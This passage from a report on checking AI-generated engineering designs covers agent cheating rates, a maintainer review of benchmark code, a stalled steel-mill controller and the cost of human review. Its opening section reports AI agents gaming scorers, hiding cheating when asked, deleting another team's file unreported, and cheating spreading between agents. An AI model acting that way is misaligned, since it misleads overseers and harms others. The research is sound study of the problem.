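In the examples so far, the design scored too well because of luck or an oversight, but AI agents also sometimes cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The US standards agency NIST links the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model can settle on an unintended solution because it earns a high reward.

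Cheating rates differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were at the bottom of the ranking, at 50.9% and 62.8%. Some estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

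Gray Swan counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating, including tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report this.

Even the lowest rate could matter in an automated search. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of 1,000 attempts, eight candidates are cheats, and they may well have the highest scores. Gray Swan did not test design searches, where the rate could be higher or lower. Teams of agents may be even more vulnerable. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted,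 94% cheated. AlphaEvolve puts earlier high-scoring programs into its prompts to guide new ones, so a successful cheat could plausibly spread through a search in a similar way.

Cheating also inflates AI systems' scores on public benchmarks. The security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and audited each attempt. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026). Strict instructions not to cheat reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is not reliable either. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

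An engineering agent could cheat by changing the test. For example, an agent that has to remove every breach of the building code might reduce the loads in the input file and leave the weak beam unchanged. The usual protection is to keep the evaluator and its data where the agent can't edit them. That doesn't protect against a design that exploits a flaw in the simulator. If the simulator records a boiler's temperature once a minute, a controller can score well while causing a dangerous 20-second spike every time the burner starts.

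A reviewer who compares the input file with the project's requirements should find the altered loads. To find the spike, they would need to know how the controller works and how the simulator takes its readings. Efroni cautions that both people and language models can be unreliable at detecting reward hacking.

### When maintainers reviewed code that had passed its tests

The best direct comparison between an automated score and human review comes from software. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from public software projects. An AI agent changes the code, and an automated grader runs tests to see whether the change solves the problem.

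METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, which produces documentation; and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 pull requests covering 95 of the benchmark's problems. Five AI models had written the code, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change. For each one, the maintainers accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

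Some rejections would have happened whoever wrote the code, because maintainers differ in taste and strictness. To estimate how many, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of the AI's attempts, while the maintainers would have accepted about 23% before the adjustment and about 34% after it. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

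The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 80%, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its margins of error. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers are as likely to be too strict with AI code as with human code. Still, the gap exists with or without the adjustment, and it appears in all three projects.

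METR notes that the models are more than a year old and that current ones may do better. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the old human-written changes. Many rejections were for code quality, which includes wordy code and departures from a project's conventions. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of these problems, and does not regard the gap as a basic limit on what the models can do.

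Maintainers rejected other changes for more serious reasons. Some broke other parts of the software, and some passed the tests without solving the original problem. But the study doesn't measure how often AI code contains dangerous faults. A maintainer can reject a safe change because it is untidy, or accept a dangerous one because the fault is hard to see, and METR did not put the changes into service to check. The 24-point gap measures how much stricter the maintainers were than the automated tests.

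Engineering firms also have requirements that a simulator doesn't test, such as formulas with traceable sources and drawings that a contractor can follow. There is probably some gap, then, between the infrastructure designs that pass a benchmark and those that reviewers would accept. The size of that gap could be quite different from the one for Python library code, because the firms' requirements have little to do with a library's conventions. To measure how well reviewers find dangerous faults, researchers need to test them on designs with known faults.

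## A steel-mill controller that scored best and then stalled

In the steel-rolling study by Siboni and colleagues, a language model wrote the best controller for a simulated mill. The controller stops partway through some jobs and never finishes them. The program is short enough for a person to trace the failure by hand. Siboni and colleagues also ran several automated checks on it, so an engineer can compare the results of those checks with what can be learned from reading the program.

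### The task and the winning controller

A hot rolling mill squeezes a slab of steel between rollers in repeated passes until it is thin enough. *Coupling of an analytical rolling model and reinforcement learning* (Idzik, Krämer and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure that about 95% of steel products are rolled at least once. Each pass needs three settings: how much thickness to remove, how long to wait before the next pass and how fast to turn the rollers. These settings affect the steel's final temperature and the size of its crystal grains, and finer grains make stronger steel. Experts usually plan the passes with rules of thumb and simulations.

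In the standard job Siboni and colleagues used, the controller must roll a 100 mm slab at 1,100 °C into a 10 mm plate at 900 °C and refine its grains from 200 to 12 micrometres. The controller is a Python function. Before each pass, it receives measurements of the slab and the mill and a list of the thickness reductions the simulator will allow. The job ends when the slab reaches its target thickness or after 25 passes. The score deducts five points for every pass, adds or subtracts points for grain size and use of the mill's capacity, and gives up to 25 points each for the final grain size and temperature.

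The search consisted of 52 runs, 49 of them using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and took 730 rounds. In each round, the language model usually proposed three strategies, chose one, wrote the code and received a detailed breakdown of the results on eight simulated jobs. The median run's best controller scored 30.4, below the 41.0 scored by a simple controller that the researchers wrote by hand. The handwritten controller cut 80% of the mill's limit until the slab was close to its target, always waited ten seconds, and set the speed from the temperature error. One run found a controller that scored 55.5.

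On a wider set of 81 ordinary cases, the winner averaged 60.9 and the baseline 46.7. The winner's lead was 31% on this set, compared with 35% on the jobs used in the search. Choosing the best of many controllers therefore doesn't seem to have inflated its score much, although the wider set varied the same features of the job as the search did. Most of the improvement came from temperature control. The winner's average error in the final temperature was 7.7 degrees, against 38.8 for the baseline. Siboni and colleagues caution that a better hand-written controller could narrow the gap.

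The winner also broke the mill's force and torque limits 13 times in the 81 cases, compared with 4 times for the baseline. Violations lower the score but are not forbidden, so a controller can make up the lost points with better steel. Eleven of the 13 violations involved torque, the twisting load on the rollers. In the part of the program that the researchers published, the rolling speed depends on force, but torque does not appear. That part is condensed, so the full program may account for torque, but an engineer reading the condensed version would have good reason to ask whether it does.

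### Fifteen nanometres too thick

Siboni and colleagues then tried the controller on 42 jobs outside the range of the 81, such as thicker slabs, thinner targets and mills with lower limits. It stalled in five of them.

In one of these jobs, the target was 2 mm. The slab reached 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove. Two of the simulator's rules then mattered:

- It offers cuts in steps of 0.1 mm, and never allows one larger than the mill's limit, 70% of the slab's thickness or the thickness that remains to be removed. Here the remaining thickness was the tightest of these, so the largest allowed cut was 3.4 mm.
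- It ignores any cut below 1 mm. The pass still counts, but the slab stays the same.

In simplified form, the controller chose its cut like this:

```
remaining = thickness - target

if remaining <= largest_allowed_cut:
    cut = remaining                        # finish the slab
else:
    cut = thickness * (1 - exp(-strain))   # keep reducing it
```

Strain measures how much a pass deforms the steel. The controller sets it to 0.8 when the grains are more than twice the target size, 0.4 when they are somewhat too large, and 0.1 when they are fine enough.

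The finishing rule did not apply, because 3.400015 is greater than 3.4. The difference is 15 nanometres. The controller therefore moved to the second rule with a strain of 0.1, which gave

5.400015 × (1 − *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>) ≈ 0.51 mm

This cut is less than 1 mm, so the simulated mill ignored it. The controller kept receiving the same measurements and choosing the same cut until the job ran out of passes. With coarser grains, the same rule would have produced a cut of about 1.8 or 3.0 mm, and rolling would have continued.

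No mill can measure thickness to 15 nanometres. The sensor maker Micro-Epsilon advertises a gauge for hot mills accurate to within 10 micrometres, an error more than 600 times as large. On a real mill, measurement error could therefore determine which of the two rules applied, so a simulation of the same job could not reliably predict whether the controller would stall.

The likely damage is a spoiled slab. Idzik and colleagues explain that long waits between passes can leave steel outside its specification, and that mills sometimes scrap or downgrade such material. A real mill would probably have an operator who noticed the slab going back and forth without getting thinner. An equivalent fault could do more harm in a controller that nobody is watching, such as one that runs a remote pumping station.

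### What each check revealed

| Check | What it covered | Result | Evidence of the stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search score | 8 simulated jobs | 55.5, against 41.0 for the baseline | None |
| Ordinary cases | 81 simulated jobs | 60.9, against 46.7 for the baseline | None in the score |
| Shifted cases | 42 simulated jobs | 41.8, against 37.2 for the baseline | Stalled in 5 jobs |
| Automated audit | 11 written requirements | Three safety properties proved | None |
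| The program's text | Every rule in it | A branch that can never run | A clue, for a reader who noticed it |

An engineer who saw only the average score, even for the 42 shifted cases, would have no reason to suspect that the controller sometimes fails to finish. The controller did so well on other jobs, especially on mills that allow only small cuts, that it still beat the baseline overall. The problem shows up when the cases are separated by type. On thin targets of 2 to 4 mm, the controller averaged −17.2, compared with 33.1 for the baseline. On jobs that changed every condition at once, it averaged 26.9, compared with 59.5. The controller was ahead in the other six groups.

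### An audit with no rule about progress

The automated audit inspected the structure of the code, for example to find divisions by zero or attempts to open files, and calculated the range of possible outputs. It also used Z3, a program that searches for an input that would break a stated rule and proves the rule if no such input exists. Where Z3 could not handle the code, the audit ran the controller on 207 test inputs.

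Three of the 11 requirements concerned safety: the controller must never cut the slab below its target thickness, exceed the mill's limit for one pass or request a negative cut. The audit proved all three for all 174 controllers in the study. These proofs add little, because the list of allowed cuts already contains the first two limits, and the simulator enforces that list whatever the controller requests. A controller that never cut anything would also satisfy all three.

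In computer science, a safety property means that something bad never happens, while a liveness property means that something good eventually does. "The slab reaches its target" is a liveness property, and the audit had no requirement of that kind. Two of its test inputs, slabs 0.1 mm and 0.5 mm above their targets, came close to exposing the problem. But the audit examined individual decisions, and a cut of 0.5 mm is legal. It becomes a fault only because the mill does not act on it and the controller repeats it.

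Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in programs that choose a robot's next action. Some programs that software had generated to satisfy a formal specification could still enter loops from which the robot could never reach its goal. The researchers now check each program for such loops before allowing it to run. Infrastructure controllers can have the same problem because many of their written requirements are prohibitions. A reservoir controller that keeps its gates shut will never release too much water, but the reservoir may overflow.

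A rule for the steel mill might require every pass to remove at least 1 mm until the slab is finished. The controller's 0.5 mm cut would have broken it. The rule would also have to forbid any pass that leaves less than 1 mm to remove, because the simulator would then ignore every cut small enough to be legal. Siboni and colleagues conclude from the stall that specifications must cover progress as well as safety.

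Siboni and colleagues report that the audit tool had wrongly proved one property for 63 controllers. They explain that the tool has to translate Python into logical formulas and can't translate everything. If it translates only one side of an if/else statement and carries on, it can prove something that is true of only half the program. The tool now discards the result in that situation. An engineer who receives a proof therefore needs some reason to trust the translator as well as Z3. The audit's milder warnings also didn't help much in choosing a controller, since higher-scoring controllers had slightly more of them.

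### What a reader could have noticed

The published part of the controller contains another rule, meant for slabs that are nearly finished. If the remaining thickness is less than the largest allowed cut, the controller splits the work into two passes. But the simulator never allows a cut larger than the remaining thickness, so the rule never runs.

In this case, the code that never runs was a clue that the language model had got the relationship between the two quantities wrong, and the finishing rule depends on the same two quantities. A reader who followed this up would see that the finishing rule applies only when the remaining thickness and the allowed cut match almost exactly, and would then ask what happens when they don't. At its gentlest setting, the other rule removes 9.5% of the slab's thickness, which is less than 1 mm for any slab thinner than about 10 mm. Only one of the eight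 jobs in the search had a target below 10 mm, so the search provided little feedback that could have led the language model to correct this.

That reasoning takes a few minutes to follow for someone who already knows the answer. A reviewer who didn't would also need to know the limit on allowed cuts and how the simulator treats cuts below 1 mm, neither of which is in the controller. Someone given only the Python function could find nothing wrong with a 0.5 mm cut. Siboni and colleagues once described the rule that never runs as a working part of the controller's strategy, a cautious mode for jobs with little left to cut. They know both the simulator and the steel well, so a busy reviewer could plausibly make the same mistake.

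The advantage of readable code was clearer after the simulator exposed the stall, because the researchers could trace the numbers to the comparison that failed. A programmer could then add a small tolerance to that comparison or, where the limits allow, raise any cut below 1 mm to 1 mm. The repaired controller would need new tests, but the engineer would know which jobs to test first.

### The case for more simulation

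Simulation revealed this fault quickly, since one simulated job takes well under a second. For most controllers, scores on ordinary cases were also a good guide to ranking on shifted ones. Across 156 controllers, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. An engineer could have used the ordinary scores alone to discard poor controllers.

A correlation across the whole pool is less informative about the top controller, which is the one a company would install. Siboni and colleagues also ran a second set of searches, which restarted on a fixed schedule and never produced a controller that scored above 51.6 on the eight search jobs. Yet the best controller from that set, chosen on the ordinary cases, averaged 51.2 on the shifted cases, compared with 41.8 for the overall winner.

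To avoid depending on one controller, they also tested a portfolio of four. They started with the controller that did best on the 81 ordinary cases, then added, one at a time, whichever controller most improved the results on cases where the others did badly. For each new job, the simulator runs all four and keeps the one with the highest score. If one stalls in the simulation, another usually finishes.

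Using the portfolio raised the average on the shifted cases from 41.8 to 58.7. On thin targets, the average rose from −17.2 to 49.1, well above the baseline. On jobs that changed every condition at once, the portfolio averaged 53.6, still below the baseline's 59.5. Getting most of the benefit didn't require reading any code or knowing that the stall existed.

For a mill that can simulate every job before rolling it, this is a strong alternative to inspection. But it depends on the simulator being accurate for the particular slab. With an error of a few micrometres, a job that finishes in simulation could stall in the mill. If a firm still wanted an engineer to approve the code, the engineer would have to review all four programs and the procedure for choosing between them.

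### The comparisons nobody made

Siboni and colleagues did not ask any engineers who were unaware of the stall to review the controller. Their study therefore shows that a reviewer with some knowledge of the simulator could find the fault from the text, but not how often reviewers would find it. No one ran the controller on a real mill.

The researchers also chose not to compare their programs with neural policies, partly because their audit works on Python code and cannot be applied to neural networks. Other methods can check neural policies. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model wrote the weights of neural policies directly, and a separate tool then checked every network against formal requirements.

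Idzik and colleagues had already used a neural network to plan rolling passes and tried one of its plans on a laboratory mill. They used a different model of the process and different goals, so their results don't show which kind of controller performs better. A neural policy could also stall, and running it on the same 42 jobs would reveal this just as quickly. But an engineer who saw a slab stuck at 5.4 mm would have no line of code to correct, and would have to retrain the network or add a rule to override it.

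## The argument for preferring a design that can be read

The steel-mill program was readable and still stalled, and simulation exposed the fault before anyone found it by reading. For the chance of catching a dangerous fault by reading to justify giving up performance, five premises have to be true:

1. Some dangerous faults survive testing.
2. A qualified reader can see them in the artefact.
3. A reviewer will find enough of them.
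4. The reviewer has the time to look and the authority to stop the design.
5. The harm avoided is worth more than the performance given up and the cost of the review.

If any of the first four is false, reading the design prevents few or no accidents. The fifth depends on how much money and risk are involved, which a company can try to estimate.

### Objections to the premises

A substation is harder to test than a medical diagnostic program. Researchers can try the program on thousands of patients and count its mistakes, but a power company may build a particular substation only once, and it can simulate only the dangers that its simulator reproduces. This weakens the objection that the remedy for faults that survive testing is better testing. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, makes a similar objection about medicine, where doctors often use treatments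 without knowing why they work. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, checking that a method gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it does so.

The fault may also not be visible in the code. The steel-mill controller requested a cut of 0.5 mm, which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the simulated mill ignores cuts below 1 mm. Clear code can still fail because its behaviour depends on equipment, timing and inputs that it doesn't describe. A firm can reduce this problem by giving the reviewer the equipment manuals and the simulator's assumptions. Some faults will stay hidden, such as a sensor that an installer has wired backwards, so the argument for readable designs depends on how many of the other faults a reviewer could see.

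Reviewers may miss even visible faults if they rarely see any. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, points out that better AI makes the remaining errors rarer, and that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Much of the evidence comes from people who scan images for tumours or weapons, so it may not fully apply to engineers working out how a design behaves. Airports counter the problem by inserting fake threats into X-ray images so that screeners see threats more often, as Cymek (2024) describes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. An engineering firm could plant known faults in some designs, which would also let it measure how many its reviewers find.

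The collapse of a pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in March 2018, which killed six people, shows what can happen when a reviewer lacks time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the collapse to errors in the designer's calculations for a connection between the deck and the truss, and named an inadequate independent review as a contributing cause. The reviewing firm had bid $110,000, but accepted $61,000 for the same scope of work and cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven. Its engineer told NTSB investigators that he had suggested analysing the connections at the start, but that the designer had not agreed to the time and budget for it. He analysed the finished bridge as a whole, and the firm certified the design.

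AI could worsen reviewers' shortage of time by producing more designs. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate. The agency would approve 50% more harmful applications than before. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that skimming becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful. A firm can answer these objections by limiting how many designs each reviewer takes on and paying for a full review, but it then has to count the full cost. If it assumes the catch rate of a ten-week review, it has to include the cost of all ten weeks, not just seven.

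The last premise is the hardest to defend in general, because the company is certain to lose performance, while the design it gives up may have had no faults. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that many practitioners would rather keep an accurate black box and add explanations afterwards. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that such explanations are likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that people should build interpretable models from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although very small models almost always lose some accuracy. This debate is mostly about predictions from data, in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. For engineering designs, the performance loss ranges from almost nothing for some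 traffic-light programs to a great deal for radio chips, so a firm has to judge its own case.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a firm has two designs for the same job, and both have passed their tests. One scores better but nobody can read it. The other is readable. The comparison uses five quantities:

- *L* is the average loss, in euros, if a dangerous fault stays in the design. It allows for the chance that the fault never causes an accident. For example, a fault with a 10% chance of causing a €5 billion accident has an *L* of €500 million.
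- *p* is the probability that a design that has passed its tests still contains such a fault.
- *r* is the extra catch rate from being able to read the design. It is the share of those remaining faults that a review finds and the firm fixes, minus the share that a review of the unreadable design would have caught.
- Δ*B* is the value in euros of the performance given up over the design's life, less any savings because readable designs are easier to maintain.
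- *C* is the extra cost of reviewing the readable design.

If a review of the unreadable design would catch nothing, the expected loss from choosing it is *L*·*p*. For the readable design, the expected loss is *L*·*p*·(1 − *r*), plus Δ*B* and *C*. The readable design is therefore the better choice when

*L*·*p*·*r* > Δ*B* + *C*

The result is the same even if reviewers would catch some faults in the unreadable design, because the share they would catch cancels out. The rule assumes that both designs are equally likely to contain a dangerous fault and that a fault in either would do the same damage.

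Simpler versions of this rule are common. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the standard cost-loss model, in which an organisation sends an AI system's answer for review whenever the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. This is the same rule if the reviewer is perfect and the designs perform equally well. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for reviewers who miss some errors, and its condition reduces to *L*·*p*·*r* > *C*. The rule for choosing between two designs also includes Δ*B*, the difference in their performance.

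Suppose *L* is €500 million, *p* is 1 in 1,000, and Δ*B* and *C* add up to €180,000. The expected loss from a remaining fault, *L*·*p*, is €500,000. The readable design is worth choosing if *r* is above 180,000 / 500,000, or 0.36, which means that being able to read the design has to let reviewers catch more than 36% of the dangerous faults that testing missed. Only experiments with reviewers can show whether that is realistic.

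The table gives the value that *r* must exceed for other losses and probabilities, with Δ*B* + *C* still at €180,000. "Performance wins" means that even a reviewer who caught every fault would not justify the readable design.

| Loss *L* | *p* = 1 in 100 | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | 0.18 | Performance wins | Performance wins |
| €500 million | 0.04 | 0.36 | Performance wins |
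| €2 billion | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The higher-performing design is the better choice whenever *L*·*p* is below €180,000. If the loss *L* is €500 million, that means a *p* below about 1 in 2,800. Better testing can therefore remove the reason to prefer a readable design, if it actually lowers *p* that far.

Nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 1,000 for a design that a firm builds once, so it is often more useful to calculate the break-even probability. If the firm believes that reading would catch half of the remaining faults, the readable design is worth its extra cost when *p* is above roughly 1 in 1,400. The engineers then only have to judge whether the true figure is above or below that. If they can't tell, the two choices have similar expected costs as far as anyone knows, and the firm might reasonably decide on other grounds.

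Safety law can shift the break-even point. British employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes a 1949 court judgment under which an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but its rules of thumb set the threshold at up to three times the benefit for risks to workers and two to ten times for risks to the public. If all of *L* represented harm to the public, a factor of two would lower the required *r* in the worked example from 0.36 to 0.18, and a factor of ten would lower it to 0.036.

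The rule also treats review as all or nothing, although a firm could review part of a design. If only a few pages of a program contain code that can open a relief valve, reading those pages may be worthwhile even when reading the whole program isn't. Reviewers don't always choose a partial check. In an experiment reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model that reviewed drafts usually checked either every line or none, even though partial checks had some value. It switched between the two near the point where the costs in its instructions broke even.

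### When the assumptions fail

**Unequal fault rates.** A readable design may be more or less likely to contain a dangerous fault than its rival. If the probabilities are *p*<sub>R</sub> for the readable design and *p*<sub>U</sub> for the unreadable one, and a review of the unreadable one catches nothing, the rule becomes

*L*·[*p*<sub>U</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>(1 − *r*)] > Δ*B* + *C*

With *p*<sub>U</sub> still at 1 in 1,000 and the other figures unchanged, a readable design that is twice as likely to be faulty is the better choice only if *r* exceeds 0.68. If it is half as likely to be faulty, it is the better choice even when the reviewer finds nothing.

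Researchers have often claimed that readable programs cope better than neural policies with unfamiliar situations, which would make *p*<sub>R</sub> smaller. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-examined some of these claims and found that part of the apparent advantage came from other differences that the comparisons had not controlled for. It also found that neural policies tend to be more sensitive to the reward function, because they optimise it better. A neural policy may therefore be more likely to exploit a mistake in the score. But readable programs can do this too, as the readable steel-mill controller did when it gained points while breaking torque limits. Without evidence about its own designs, a firm has no good reason to assume a difference in either direction.

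**Reviewers and tests that miss the same faults.** A review adds nothing by finding a fault that testing would have found anyway. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out how much two checks achieve together. Each fault has one probability of escaping the tests and another of escaping the reviewer. Averaged over all faults,

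P(both miss) = P(tests miss) × P(reviewer misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the faults that are hard to find by testing also tend to be hard to find by reading.

Suppose half of all dangerous faults are easy to find by testing and half are hard. Tests catch 90% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones, while a reviewer catches 80% of the easy faults and 20% of the hard ones. Without testing, the reviewer would catch half of all faults. But 90% of the faults that survive testing are hard ones, so the reviewer catches only 26% of the survivors, less than the 36% the firm needed in the worked example. If the reviewer instead caught 20% of the easy faults and 80% of the hard ones, the share would be 74%.

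A reader may well be better than a simulator at finding an instruction that runs only when two sensors fail together, because the simulator may never produce that combination. Slow interactions between several controllers are probably hard for both. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues, 2017), a case study of mostly industrial projects, found that automated bug-finding tools mostly detected different defects from testing, but that reviews also found the defects the tools detected. A firm that already runs such tools should therefore leave the faults they find out of *r*.

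People can also become less attentive when they know about an earlier check. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had students inspect images of circuit boards. Students who believed a robot had already checked the boards found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2.

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, nearly every design that reaches the reviewer is sound, so wrongly rejecting even a small share of them can be expensive. If the reviewer rejects a share *f* of sound designs and each mistake costs *K*, the firm should add about *f*·*K* to the right-hand side of the rule. With *f* at 5% and *K* at €1 million, this adds €50,000 and raises the required *r* from 0.36 to 0.46.

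Some reviewers are far too strict. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) tested automated judges on programs that carry out tasks on a computer. The judges rejected between 69% and 94% of the unreliable programs, but accepted only 11% to 40% of the reliable ones. If a reviewer rejected 60% of sound designs and each of those rejections cost €1 million, the review would not be worthwhile even if it caught every flawed design. In practice, many objections cost much less because the designer answers the reviewer's question the same afternoon.

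A warning can also have no effect. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) separates the chance that an auditor detects a fault from the chance that anyone reports it. In the worked example, *r* would be 0.36 if a reviewer noticed 60% of the remaining faults and the firm acted on 60% of the warnings.

If designers expect someone to read their work, they may run fewer tests, which would raise *p*. The formula for unequal fault rates covers this case too. If reading catches half of the remaining faults, the readable design is still the better choice when less testing raises its *p* by 20%, but not when it raises it by 30%.

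Cymek's experiments are mildly reassuring. Participants looked for rare targets in simulated mammograms, either alone or in pairs working one after the other. When neither partner saw the other's results, people in pairs searched no less than people working alone, even when they knew a second inspection would follow. In a second experiment, the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks and spent less time searching, but the pairs still found more targets than individuals. Designers with a deadline may behave differently from volunteers in a laboratory. A firm can protect itself by setting the list of tests before design work begins.

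### When better performance is itself safety

For some systems, giving up performance means accepting more accidents. Suppose an unreadable grid controller would prevent one more blackout over its life than a readable one, and a blackout costs €20 million, so Δ*B* is €20 million. With *L* at €500 million and *r* at 0.5, the readable controller is the better choice only if *p* is above 8%, which would be a very high fault rate for a design that had passed serious testing.

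Aircraft engineers have faced a choice of this kind with TCAS, the system on large airliners that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS follows many handwritten rules. Its planned successor, ACAS X, uses a table of numbers that a computer calculates by minimising the expected penalty for collisions, unnecessary alerts and abrupt manoeuvres. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, compared the two in millions of simulated encounters. For every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen with no system, about 36 would happen with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. To prefer TCAS for its readability, a regulator would have to believe that being able to read the rules prevents more collisions than switching to the table would.

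The TCAS rules were not easy to work with either. A revision with only a few changes took nearly six years to develop and validate. People can still inspect the costs and the models of aircraft behaviour used to produce the ACAS X table. Over fifteen months and nine versions, experts also examined individual encounters and adjusted the costs when they disliked the advice. For example, the first three versions issued instructions to climb or descend more often than TCAS did, and later versions issued them less often.

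A safety benefit measured in a simulator has the same weaknesses as any other score. If the simulator leaves out a kind of storm damage, it may overstate how many blackouts a controller prevents and also hide the controller's faults. A firm that doubts the simulator when estimating *p* should doubt it equally when estimating Δ*B*.

The readable design sometimes also prevents more failures. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural policy to reroute power through a simulated grid with 14 substations. They recorded its choices whenever a line was above 85% of its limit, then trained a decision tree to imitate them. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to reach one of 100 possible answers. In 100 simulated three-week periods, the tree kept the grid running to the end 59 times, the neural policy 37 times, and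 doing nothing three times. Δ*B* is negative here, so the tree would be the better choice even if nobody found a fault by reading it, as long as the review cost less than the improvement was worth.

The neural policy was only partly trained, and Dmitruka and Freivalds caution that longer training could change the result. The survival figures also do not show that the tree briefly pushed one line above 120% of its limit during a run it completed.

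### Designs that are cheap to reverse

A firm that can quickly undo a bad design has a smaller *L*. Suppose a faulty traffic-light program causes delays that cost €50,000 a day, and the city notices and restores the old program after two days. The loss is €100,000. Even if *p* is as high as 1 in 100, *L*·*p* is only €1,000, which would pay for a few hours of an engineer's time. If the unreadable program noticeably shortens journeys, the city should probably install it and watch the results.

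Software makes this kind of retreat easy. *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves each version of a design model that passes its automatic checks and returns to the last saved version if a later one fails. The AI also proposes one small change at a time, because engineers rarely accept a sweeping rewrite but can check a small change against the parts around it. That lowers *C* and probably raises *r*.

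Reversing a design may not reverse the harm it caused. An engineer can restore the old settings of a grid's protection system in minutes, but replacing a transformer that burned out under the new settings can take many months. The firm also has to notice the problem and act on it. On the Florida bridge, workers found cracks at least three weeks before the collapse. The designers repeatedly said the cracks were not a safety concern, and traffic was passing underneath when the bridge fell.

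## How well people find faults by reading

In the worked example above, the readable design is worth choosing only if reading it catches more than 36% of the dangerous faults that testing missed. Since the 1970s, researchers have counted how many faults people find by reading, mostly in short programs and calculations that other people wrote. Many of the experiments are decades old, and programming tools have changed a great deal since, but human attention and memory have not, so the results are still useful evidence about readers.

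### Reading compared with testing

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes formal inspections, in which a small team goes through a design or program piece by piece to look for errors. At the insurance company Aetna, teams of three to five people inspected the design and then the code of a program with 4,439 statements, and found 38 errors per thousand statements. Programmers found another eight per thousand when they tested the individual parts, and later tests and six months of use revealed no more.

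The inspections found 82% of the known errors. But they came before testing, so they could have found easy errors that testing would have caught anyway. Fagan also had no comparable team that only tested this program, and nobody knows how many errors were never found.

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, made a controlled comparison with 32 professional programmers and 42 students. Each person looked for faults in three small programs and used a different method on each:

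- Code readers worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification. They could not run the program.
- Functional testers chose test inputs from the specification, without seeing the code.
- Structural testers chose inputs from the code until they had run every statement.

The professionals found about 60% of the faults by reading, 50% by functional testing and 39% by structural testing. They also found faults faster by reading, at about 3.3 an hour against 1.8 by testing. These results surprised the professionals, who had mostly used functional testing and thought it the most effective method. The students did no better by reading than by functional testing.

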